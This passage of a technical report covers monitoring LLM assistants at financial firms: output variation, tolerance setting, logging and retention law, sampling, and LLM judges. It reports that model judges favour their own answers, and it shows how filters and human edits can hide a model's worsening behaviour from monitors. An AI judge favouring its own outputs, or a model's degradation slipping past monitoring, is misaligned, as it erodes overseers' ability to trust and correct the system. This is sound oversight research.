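The best-known measurements in finance come from *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), which uses "drift" for what this report calls run-to-run variation: differences between repeated runs. Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models at temperatures of 0 and 0.2 on three tasks: answering questions from the 2024 annual reports of three US banks, writing short client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of runs that produced identical text.

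| Model | Document answers, temperature 0 | Document answers, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% |

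Database queries were perfectly stable for four of the five models, probably because queries must follow a strict syntax. Document answers varied much more. The abstract reports their drift as 25–75%, but the body uses the same range for the share of answers that stayed identical at a temperature of 0.2. The detailed results range from 12.5% to 87.5%.

Khatchadourian and Franco have too little evidence for their conclusion that larger models are too inconsistent for regulated work and that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters instead. The worst result comes from a single large model, and with 16 runs its true consistency could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Comparing exact text also counts harmless rewording as a failure.

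Newer work compares decisions instead. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half of them alerts about suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case. But only 52% and 45% followed the most common path, meaning the same tool calls in the same order with the same inputs and results.

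In one of three runs of the same case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes with one phrase and found nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different phrase and found a record of 50 similar cases. It made the same decision every time. If a bank approved an agent because of the checks it carries out, a baseline of decisions alone would not show a change in those checks. A baseline of the agent's exact steps would be very noisy, so the bank might instead score whether the agent made each required check. An agent can also repeat the same mistake, so agreement between runs does not show that a decision is right.

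Other tasks vary by very different amounts:

- *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance lay between different responses and only about 4% between repeats.
- In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined identical simulated data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.
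- Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked eight models to summarise the main themes in 100 customer comments, ten times for each of three questions. Even with Claude Fable 5, the steadiest of the models that returned enough valid answers, 62% of themes on average had no match in another run.

Firms cannot borrow a figure for run-to-run variation from somebody else's task. They have to measure their own.

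### Measuring ordinary variation

A tolerance has to be larger than the differences that appear when nothing has changed. For a fixed set of test questions, those differences come only from the model giving different answers to the same question. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the standard error of the average score, a measure of its typical chance error, as

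SE = √( average of p_i(1 − p_i) / (N × R) ),

where p_i is the chance of success on question *i*, N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs of each. Suppose the firm asks 100 questions ten times each, and the assistant always hands over 80 of them and hands over the other 20 half the time. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.05, so the standard error is 0.7 percentage points.

A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 results as independent draws with an overall handover rate of 90%. This gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which is too large because it counts lasting differences between questions as random variation. In the coding tests run by Zhou and colleagues, this mistake typically made the margin of error for a fixed set of questions about twice as wide as it should have been, so a real change could go undetected. They recommend starting with two or three runs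 per question to estimate the variation before running more.

The firm should spread these runs over several days. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that variation at temperature zero tended to affect whole groups of questions within a session, probably because of how the provider's servers processed requests at the time. A thousand runs in one afternoon may therefore contain much less information than the formula assumes.

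Live traffic varies more because the questions change too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives a formula for the average gap between two measured rates when the true rate has stayed the same:

average gap = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²), with σ² = p(1 − p)/n for a sample of size n.

If the assistant's handover rate stays at 8%, two samples of 100 conversations will differ by 3.1 percentage points on average, so a rise from 8% to 11% between two days is ordinary.

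### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance also has to be smaller than the smallest change that would do harm. Staff should work out the size of that change from its consequences before they see the test results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin calculated from the data shows only which effects the data rule out, and can't replace a decision about which effects matter.

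Suppose the investment firm's advisers can deal with 1,200 handovers a day, compared with 800 at approval. The firm then treats the move from 88/8/4 to 82/12/6, a total variation distance of 0.06, as the smallest harmful change, and considers a tolerance of 0.04. The next table shows how that tolerance would work for different numbers of scored conversations, assuming that the baseline rates are exact and the conversations are independent.

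| Conversations scored | Days needed | Average distance if nothing has changed | Chance of exceeding 0.04 if nothing has changed | Chance of exceeding 0.04 after the harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.032 | About 20% | About 70% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.014 | Under 1% | About 87% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | Under 0.1% | About 95% |

With one day's sample, ordinary variation and harmful change overlap. The measured distance reaches 0.06 about one day in ten even if nothing has changed, so no tolerance would work well. A tolerance of 0.04 clearly separates harmful change from ordinary variation if the sample covers ten days' conversations, but the firm then waits longer for a result. A firm that checks every day also needs a test designed for repeated checking, which a later section covers.

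In the album experiments, Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted a probability as changed if it moved by more than 0.06, or three answers out of 50. They meant this only as a description. A firm should not copy it because, by the same arithmetic, if the true probability of an answer is 88%, two sets of 50 runs from an unchanged model will differ by more than 0.06 about 28% of the time.

Forbidden recommendations need their own tolerance. If they tripled from 0.5% to 1.5% of conversations, the total variation distance would be only 0.01, well within the tolerance of 0.04, yet clients would receive 100 more of them every day. In 1,000 scored conversations, the firm would expect about five at the approved rate and 15 at the tripled rate. If it accepts up to nine, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and detect the tripling about 93% of the time.

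### When variation and harm overlap

If ordinary variation is as large as the smallest harmful change, the firm has better options than raising the tolerance until the false alarms stop. Raising it that far would mean accepting changes that the firm has already called harmful.

The simplest way to reduce the variation in a measured rate is to collect more data, though halving the variation takes four times as many conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* applies the useful planning rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. For the 8% handover rate, that is a change of 7.6 percentage points with 100 conversations and 2.4 points with 1,000.

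Asking the same questions before and after a suspected change often reduces the number of questions needed to detect it, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 coding questions. Comparing two models' overall scores from one run each could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Comparing them question by question, and averaging many runs of each, reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. The gain applies only to the questions in the set, so the firm still needs samples of live traffic to check the model's behaviour on questions it didn't think to include.

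The firm can also make the system's outputs vary less. When Bagal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 summarise 1,000 comments, 77% of themes had no match in another run. In their production system, which first sorts comments into a fixed list of themes, the figure was 10%. They measured only stability, so the fixed list could be consistently wrong. If nothing brings the variation below the harmful level, the firm can't monitor that behaviour statistically and should have a person check each case or withdraw the approval for that use.

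### What counts as staying within tolerance

A small sample may show no significant difference just because it is small. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends reversing the burden of proof through equivalence testing. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data, lies inside the tolerance. Suppose the firm accepts a handover rate between 4% and 12%, and 8% of sampled conversations are handovers. With 100 conversations, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 12.5%, so the assistant does not pass. With 1,000, the interval runs from 6.6% to 9.4%, so the assistant passes.

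Equivalence testing also avoids a problem with very large samples, where an ordinary significance test will flag a difference too small to matter.

Finally, the firm should compare new results with the original baseline and keep that baseline fixed until it formally approves a replacement. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also allow comparison with the previous period, but only the original baseline shows whether the assistant still behaves as approved. If the distribution moves by 0.02 in the same direction every month, each monthly comparison stays within a tolerance of 0.04, but after six months the assistant is 0.12 away from what the validators accepted. *TAME* (2026) found the same weakness in AI systems that repeatedly update themselves. Small permitted losses added up when each new version only had to come close to the one before.

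## What to log and how long to keep it

A firm can compare live behaviour with its baseline only if it has kept a record of both. A bank that uses a credit-scoring formula needs to keep only the applicant's data and the formula's version, because it can run the formula again and get the same score. A firm cannot reliably recreate a language model's answer by rerunning the model, so the log is the only evidence of what the client received.

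The investment firm in the example should log every conversation, although it scores only 100 a day. When compliance staff find a forbidden recommendation in the sample, they will want to search the other 9,900 conversations for similar ones. If each takes 50 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 180 gigabytes, which costs little to store.

### The log record

This table shows an invented record of one answer. The firm's approval covered version 13 of the assistant's standing instructions.

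| Field | Entry | What the firm cannot tell if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 November 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | Whether the answer came before or after a known change |
| Identifiers | Request 7f3a, conversation C-20418, provider's response 91c | Whether the fault began in the search, a tool or the model |
| Request | "Should I sell my bond fund before I retire?", plus two earlier messages | Whether clients are asking different questions |
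| Full output | "With ten years until you retire, you should sell the fund..." | Whether the answer broke a rule, including one written later |
| Model requested and model returned | Same dated name in both | Whether the firm or the provider switched to another named model |
| Provider's fingerprint | Same as at approval | Whether the provider reported a change in how it serves the model |
| System instructions | Version 14 | Whether an edit by the firm changed the answers |
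| Settings actually sent | Reasoning on, no temperature | Whether a changed setting is responsible |
| Retrieved documents | Bond fund factsheet, September 2026 version | Whether the model misread a document or the document was out of date |
| Tool calls and results | Account lookup returned the client's holdings; no transfer to an adviser | Whether a tool returned wrong data |
| Filters | Recommendation classifier scored 0.41; blocks at 0.50 | Whether a filter changed, or the model did |
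| Human edits | None | Whether staff are correcting a model that has got worse |
| Final outcome | Client placed a sell order; compliance staff phoned the client the next day | Whether the answer affected the client |

The only recorded difference from the approved conditions is the version of the instructions. Somebody at the firm had added "be as helpful as possible", so a reviewer would look at that edit first. One record can't prove the edit was responsible, but without the version number, the firm might have spent weeks questioning the provider.

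A fingerprint is a short code that some providers return to identify the configuration serving the model. The provider decides what the code covers, so an unchanged fingerprint does not prove that nothing changed. The model's name is even weaker evidence, since Google has switched Gemini models without marking the change.

The firm should keep both the text the model returned and the text the client saw. If a filter replaces a risky answer with a refusal and the log holds only the refusal, the firm can't tell whether the filter has become stricter or the model more cautious. Human edits can also hide a change in the model. If advisers used to correct 10% of the assistant's email drafts and now correct 30%, the emails clients receive may be as good as ever even though the model has become much worse.

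### Joining logs from several services

One answer can leave log entries in the chat software, the document search, the provider's service, the account system and the filter. Experts told Rao and colleagues that such scattered logging makes monitoring difficult. Matching entries by time does not work well, because if the assistant's 10,000 conversations arrive over an eight-hour day, about 20 start every minute.

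Usually, the firm's software creates an identifier when a question arrives and passes it to every service that helps answer the question. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that carries this identifier and another for the step that made the call. Each service writes the shared identifier in its own log, so a reviewer can collect all the entries with one search. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the method also works for tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software.

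An outside provider may not store the firm's identifier, so the firm should also record the provider's response identifier, which it can quote when asking the provider to investigate. A separate conversation identifier links the questions that one client asks in a session.

### Making later changes visible

A log is weak evidence if somebody could have changed it after a complaint. Append-only storage lets software add records but blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting them before a set date.

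Hashing makes changes visible instead of blocking them. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, and changing "could" to "should" produces a completely different code. The firm can chain the codes by computing

h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1}),

where H is the hash function, r_i is record *i*, h_{i−1} is the previous record's code and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. If somebody alters record 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

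A person who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute every hash after it. To guard against this, the firm can send the latest hash each day to somebody outside that person's control, such as an auditor. Hashing also cannot show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

### Technical standards

The most useful standard for everyday engineering is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which names the fields that describe a call to a model. It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. By default, software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are sensitive and often large. Recording tool inputs and results is also optional. A firm that keeps these defaults could collect months of response times and token counts without recording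 any of the model's answers.

For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace (the record of a request's path through the software). The firm can then let engineers see response times without letting them read clients' messages. Tracing tools often keep only a sample of traces, so OpenTelemetry advises that any function for storing the text should run even when the tool discards the trace.

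OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for most of the record above and for evaluation scores. It has no general field for a provider's fingerprint, for whether reasoning was on, or for human edits, so the firm has to add these. Its suggested minimum for retrieved documents, an identifier and a relevance score, would not show which version of the fee schedule the assistant used. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The firm should log which version of the conventions its software follows, because a renamed field can look like missing data.

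Two formal standards were also still in preparation in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and links it to the EU AI Act.

- **ISO/IEC 24970.** The draft described in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German technology organisation, calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It covers errors, retries and fallbacks in detail but does not impose a fixed format.
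- **prEN 18229-1.** The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies, includes events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system. It is written mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service.

### How long firms must keep records

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 19 (as published by the Future of Life Institute) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, but only for logs under their control. A lender that uses a hosted scoring service should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the logs. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents financial services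 law already requires.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, as the Commission had proposed in 2025. It took effect on 27 July. For credit assessment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The rules for investment firms are older and require much longer periods.

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period |
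|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | US broker-dealers | Communications sent and received that relate to their business | Three years |
| SEC Rule 204-2(a)(7) | Registered US investment advisers | Written communications about specified subjects, including advice and orders | Five years from the end of the financial year |
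| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | EU investment firms | Calls and electronic communications about certain transactions and client orders | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| FCA Handbook, SYSC 10A | UK investment firms | Much the same as under MiFID II | Five years, or up to seven if the FCA asks |

SEC Rule 17a-4 also requires broker-dealers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that can recreate the original of any changed or deleted record. A chain of hashes would not be enough by itself, because it reveals a change but cannot restore the original.

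A legal minimum retention period may be too short for monitoring. Facchini compared GPT-4.1 with itself over a year, which a firm that deleted its logs after six months could not do. A firm should keep the approval results, and enough early live traffic to compare with them, for as long as it uses the system.

### Are prompts and outputs covered records?

None of the investment-firm rules in the table mentions AI. But a message about an account from a US broker-dealer's AI assistant to a client is hard to distinguish from any other business communication, so the firm should keep it.

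The disagreement is about internal use. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a company's results and never sends the summary to anyone. One argument for keeping both the prompt and the answer is that Rule 17a-4 covers internal memoranda and communications, and the prompt may also go to an outside provider. The argument against is that a prompt is an instruction to software, much like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, and no person receives it. The case for keeping the exchange is stronger if the analyst pastes the summary into a memo or relies on it when advising a client.

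The adviser rule is narrower because it covers only the subjects it lists. An explanation of account fees may fall outside it, but a recommendation to sell a fund falls within it, even if the firm has forbidden the assistant to make one. An adviser cannot know in advance which conversations will contain such a recommendation, so it is safer to keep them all. For internal prompts, a firm can set different retention periods for different uses and write down its reasons.

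### Privacy and bank secrecy

Full logs contain clients' names, holdings and worries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK equivalent allow a firm to keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. A legal duty to keep a record can override a client's request to delete it, but only for the data the duty covers. A firm that keeps extra text for monitoring needs a separate justification and a deletion date.

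The firm can delete text when the retention period ends without breaking a chain of hashes, if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's hash in the chain. Somebody could still guess a short message by hashing likely candidates, so the software should add a random value to the text before hashing and delete that value along with the text.

Bank secrecy limits who may see the logs. Article 47 of Switzerland's Banking Act, for example, makes it a crime for bank staff and contractors to disclose client information without authority. Sending conversations to an outside monitoring company, or to a model judge on another provider's servers, could therefore create a legal problem even if the bank may keep them itself. Removing names may not solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that timestamps and activity details can help a third party identify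 a user.

### ProxyDrift: monitoring summaries instead of text

One way to reduce the conflict is to monitor structured summaries. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system used in a Microsoft product suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules there prevent staff from reading live requests. After each session, software inside the protected environment fills in 21 fields about the user's request. A language model chooses the values of 17 fields, such as intent, subject and tone, and the software measures the other four directly, including length and language. Only this summary leaves the protected environment.

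ProxyDrift then compares live requests with a set of test requests. For each field, it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance *d*, which is the square root of the divergence defined earlier. It also shuffles the test set's percentages among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances to get d_random. The alignment score is

a = max(0, 1 − d / d_random).

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the test set matches live requests no better than chance. The overall score is an average that gives less weight to fields that overlap with others.

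The company's hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.28 when compared with a week of live traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set of about 1,000 requests, built from statistics in the summaries, scored 0.92. A model judge rated the product's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old tests probably overstated its accuracy in real use. A bank could use the same method to check whether its approval tests resemble what clients ask, without anyone reading the clients' messages.

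To measure how much information the summaries preserve, Levit and colleagues had a language model write three new requests from each of 450 summaries and then classified those requests again. After they improved the categories, the average distance between the original and final summaries fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of document requested rarely changed. Common emotions were also preserved well, but rarer ones such as uncertainty often changed to "neutral". That loss might matter to an investment firm, because an uncertain client may be more likely to ask whether to sell. The test only checks whether the two steps agree, so a label could still be consistently wrong.

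The fields describe requests, not answers, which is a more serious limit for output monitoring. ProxyDrift could show that more clients are asking whether to sell, but not that the assistant has started telling them to. Levit and colleagues leave generated documents to future work. A firm could add its own fields for answers, such as whether the assistant handed over or made a recommendation, but it would need stricter thresholds than theirs. They label any alignment score of at least two-thirds "good", and the move from 88/8/4 to 82/12/6, which the investment firm treats as the smallest harmful change, would still qualify with a score of about 0.87.

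Summaries cannot replace the full text where the law requires a firm to keep the communication itself. Without the text, the firm also can't apply a new scoring rule to old answers or check whether a change in scores came from the classifier rather than the assistant. A sensible compromise is to use summaries for routine monitoring and keep the full text in restricted storage for the required period. Reviewers could then open a conversation only for a recorded reason.

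## Sampling and scoring live outputs

The investment firm's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, far more than its compliance staff can read. So the firm has to decide which conversations to score, what should score them and how much to trust the scores.

### Before release or afterwards

*Model Risk Management for LLMs*, a consultancy's poster for banks by Gallagher and Kisiala, describes two kinds of check. Software can test each response before it reaches the user, hold back any that fails and generate a replacement. The bank can also track broader measures, such as drift over time, and react when one crosses a threshold.

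Checking answers before they are sent means judging every one almost immediately, so people can't do it. Mistakes also affect clients directly, because a wrongly blocked answer leaves a client waiting or sends them to an adviser unnecessarily. Scoring answers afterwards can be slower and more careful, and a sample is enough because the aim is to learn how often something happens. But it comes too late to help a client who has already received a bad answer.

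A filter can also hide a change in the model. Suppose the model writes 250 forbidden recommendations a day and the filter blocks 200, so 50 reach clients. After an update, the model writes 500, but the firm has by then tightened the filter, which blocks 450, so 50 still reach clients. A sample of released answers shows no change, although the model now breaks the rule twice as often and clients depend much more on the filter. The firm should therefore sample blocked answers as well.

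### Random and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all traffic. But this method wastes effort when forbidden recommendations are rare. If staff review 100 conversations a day and the true rate is 0.5%, they will find one forbidden recommendation every two days on average.

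Suppose a simple rule sorts each day's traffic into 1,000 conversations that mention buying, selling or holding an investment and 9,000 routine ones. The investment conversations contain 45 of the day's 50 forbidden recommendations. If staff read 50 conversations from each group, they will find about 2.3 forbidden recommendations a day on average. The rate in this sample is 2.3%, over four times the true rate of 0.5%, because investment conversations make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic.

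Weights remove this distortion. If the software selected conversation *i* with probability π_i, that conversation stands for 1/π_i conversations, and

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ_i y_i / π_i,

where the sum covers the scored conversations, N is the number of conversations in all traffic, and y_i is 1 if conversation *i* contains a forbidden recommendation and 0 if not. An investment conversation had a 50 in 1,000 chance of selection, so it counts as 20. A routine one had a 50 in 9,000 chance, so it counts as 180. On average, staff find 2.25 forbidden recommendations among the investment conversations and 0.028 among the routine ones. Multiplying by the weights gives 45 + 5 = 50 out of 10,000, which is the true rate of 0.5%.

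| Conversations read each day | Forbidden recommendations found each day | Standard error of the overall rate after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.5 | 0.22 percentage points |
| 50 investment, 50 routine | 2.3 | 0.13 percentage points |
| 80 investment, 20 routine | 3.6 | 0.17 percentage points |

Reading more investment conversations finds more breaches, but once they make up more than half the sample, the estimate of the overall rate gets worse. If reviewers read 80 investment and 20 routine conversations a day, each routine one represents 450. A single forbidden recommendation among the 200 routine conversations read over ten days would add 0.45 percentage points to the estimated rate, nearly doubling it.

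The sorting rule can be crude, because a conversation put in the wrong group is still weighted correctly for its chance of selection. The log must record that chance, which must be above zero for every conversation. Complaints are a good way to find breaches but a poor way to measure how common they are, because the firm doesn't know how likely a client is to complain, and a client pleased with a forbidden recommendation probably won't.

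### Rules, classifiers, model judges and people

A fixed rule applies a predefined test to text or a structured field, such as whether the assistant called the tool that transfers a client to an adviser. Running it on every conversation takes almost no computing power, and it always returns the same result for the same text, so its flag rate can change only if the conversations do. Rules work poorly when wording varies. A rule that searches for "you should sell" will miss "in your position I'd be out of that fund by Christmas" and wrongly flag "an adviser can discuss whether you should sell".

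A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each text a probability, and the firm chooses the threshold for flagging. Labelling the examples is the main cost, since the classifier is cheap to run. It can recognise new phrasings that resemble its examples but may miss unfamiliar ones. In the log record shown earlier, a threshold of 0.40 instead of 0.50 would have stopped the forbidden recommendation, but it would also stop more of the acceptable answers. The firm can keep its own copy of a classifier unchanged for years, though the error rate may still shift if a provider's update changes the assistant's phrasing.

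A model judge can read the whole conversation, the current fee schedule and a written list of criteria, then return a score with reasons. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two model judges score 2,000 answers for $77.81, or about four cents an answer, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that rate, judging all 10,000 conversations would cost the firm about $390 a day, though long conversations with documents attached would cost more.

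A judge can miss a serious fault if the firm asks it for a single overall mark. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which concerns financial applications, warns that a system may do well on tone and fluency while failing on privacy, escalation or policy. It recommends using a judge as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth", alongside fixed checks and periodic review by experts. For the client assistant, this means asking the judge separately whether the answer was correct, whether it contained a recommendation and whether the client should have gone to an adviser.

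Human reviewers can consider anything the firm lets them see, including the client's holdings and what the client did next. Yang and colleagues estimate that human reviewers cost $2.50 to $3.75 per answer, and compliance specialists would presumably cost more. Reviewers also skim, tire and disagree with each other. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI-written reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct.

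The firm still needs people because its compliance staff decide what counts as a forbidden recommendation. A judge that consistently disagrees with them is applying a different rule, even if its explanations are persuasive. Two reviewers should label each reference conversation independently, and the firm should record how they settle disagreements.

### How closely model judges match experts

In some recent tests, model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, reached only 0.43.

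Results in finance are encouraging but come from small samples. *ICBCBench* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts in 72.9% of comparisons between financial research reports, more often than the experts agreed among themselves. But it had only 36 evaluations and kept only questions on which at least two experts strongly agreed, which probably made the judges' task easier. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience chose between pairs of personalised financial advice. They agreed with the judge 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On compliance questions, *EADC* (2026) reports that judge scores averaged only 0.026 higher than human scores, but for just 36 answers.

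Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement also depends on which expert opinion counts as correct. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Judges did much worse at marking student essays. The Chinese newspaper article *AI与人* (张, 2026) describes a Cambridge-led study in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate papers. Their marks matched the human degree class only about half the time, even with full marking criteria. The models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and gave more credit for length and complex sentences. They also gave nearly the same mark when they saw an essay again, so a judge can be very consistent and still wrong. Marks that bunch in the middle are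 a particular problem for monitoring because they make a fall in quality look smaller than it is.

None of these figures measures how well a judge would find forbidden recommendations. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the firm's compliance staff 99.5% of the time. The firm has to measure separately how many bad answers a judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags.

### Biases in model judges

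*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several biases that researchers have found. Judges may favour an answer because of its position in a list, its length or its tone, or because they have been told that other people prefer it. Position matters little if the judge scores one conversation at a time. Length is a bigger problem, because an update that only makes the assistant wordier could raise its scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers still scored highly when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

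Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, if a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias was two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

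Yang and colleagues compared 20 models as judges of pairs of answers of almost equal quality, and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Having the models compare answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Some of this apparent favouritism may be ignorance, since a model that cannot answer a question may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measured how readily a judge voted for other models' wrong answers on questions the judge had itself got wrong. Across repeats of four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, although some bias remained.

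Either explanation is a reason not to use the same model as both assistant and judge. If the model has learned a false rule about pension withdrawals, it may state that rule to clients and then approve the answer as judge. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A bias that stayed constant would affect the baseline and the live scores equally, but the bias may change if the firm or provider changes the assistant's model.

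### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a judge detects a behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of forbidden recommendations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged.

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, flags have two sources. If the true rate is *r*, correct flags make up r × sensitivity of all conversations, and false flags make up (1 − r) × (1 − specificity). Adding them gives

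flag rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

flag rate = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *r* gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines as having a true positive rate above the false positive rate. This condition also keeps the denominator above zero.

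Suppose the firm's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and scores all 10,000 conversations a day.

| Situation | Forbidden recommendations | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 50 | 45 | 199 | 2.44% |
| True rate doubles to 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 2.88% |
| Specificity slips to about 97.56% | 50 | 45 | 243 | 2.88% |

Only about 18% of the flags at approval are right, even though the judge is correct on about 98% of conversations. Acceptable conversations outnumber those with forbidden recommendations by 199 to one, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces far more flags than the real breaches do. This judge might still be worth using as a filter before release, since it would stop 45 of the day's 50 breaches while interrupting 199 acceptable conversations. But its raw flag rate is nearly five times the true breach rate.

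Putting 2.44% into the formula gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.5%, which is correct. The other two rows have the same flag rate as each other, although one reflects a doubling of forbidden recommendations and the other a drop of less than half a percentage point in the judge's specificity. If the firm still uses the old specificity, the formula gives a true rate of 1% in both cases, so the firm can't tell a change in the judge from a change in the assistant.

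The firm also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where f is the flag rate, n is the number of conversations the judge scored, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and people have labelled m₀ acceptable conversations and m₁ forbidden recommendations. With 1,000 acceptable conversations and 100 forbidden recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around the firm's 0.5% runs from zero to about 1.5%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity. The firm would need roughly 36,000 labelled acceptable conversations, and ten days of flags, to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points.

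The correction is much more practical for common behaviours. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 human labels narrow the confidence interval to ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most. For forbidden recommendations, almost all the extra labels should go to acceptable conversations.

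### Keeping the judge constant

A firm that mainly wants to know whether the rate has changed can avoid much of this uncertainty. If the judge stays the same, subtracting one period's formula from another's removes the separate specificity term:

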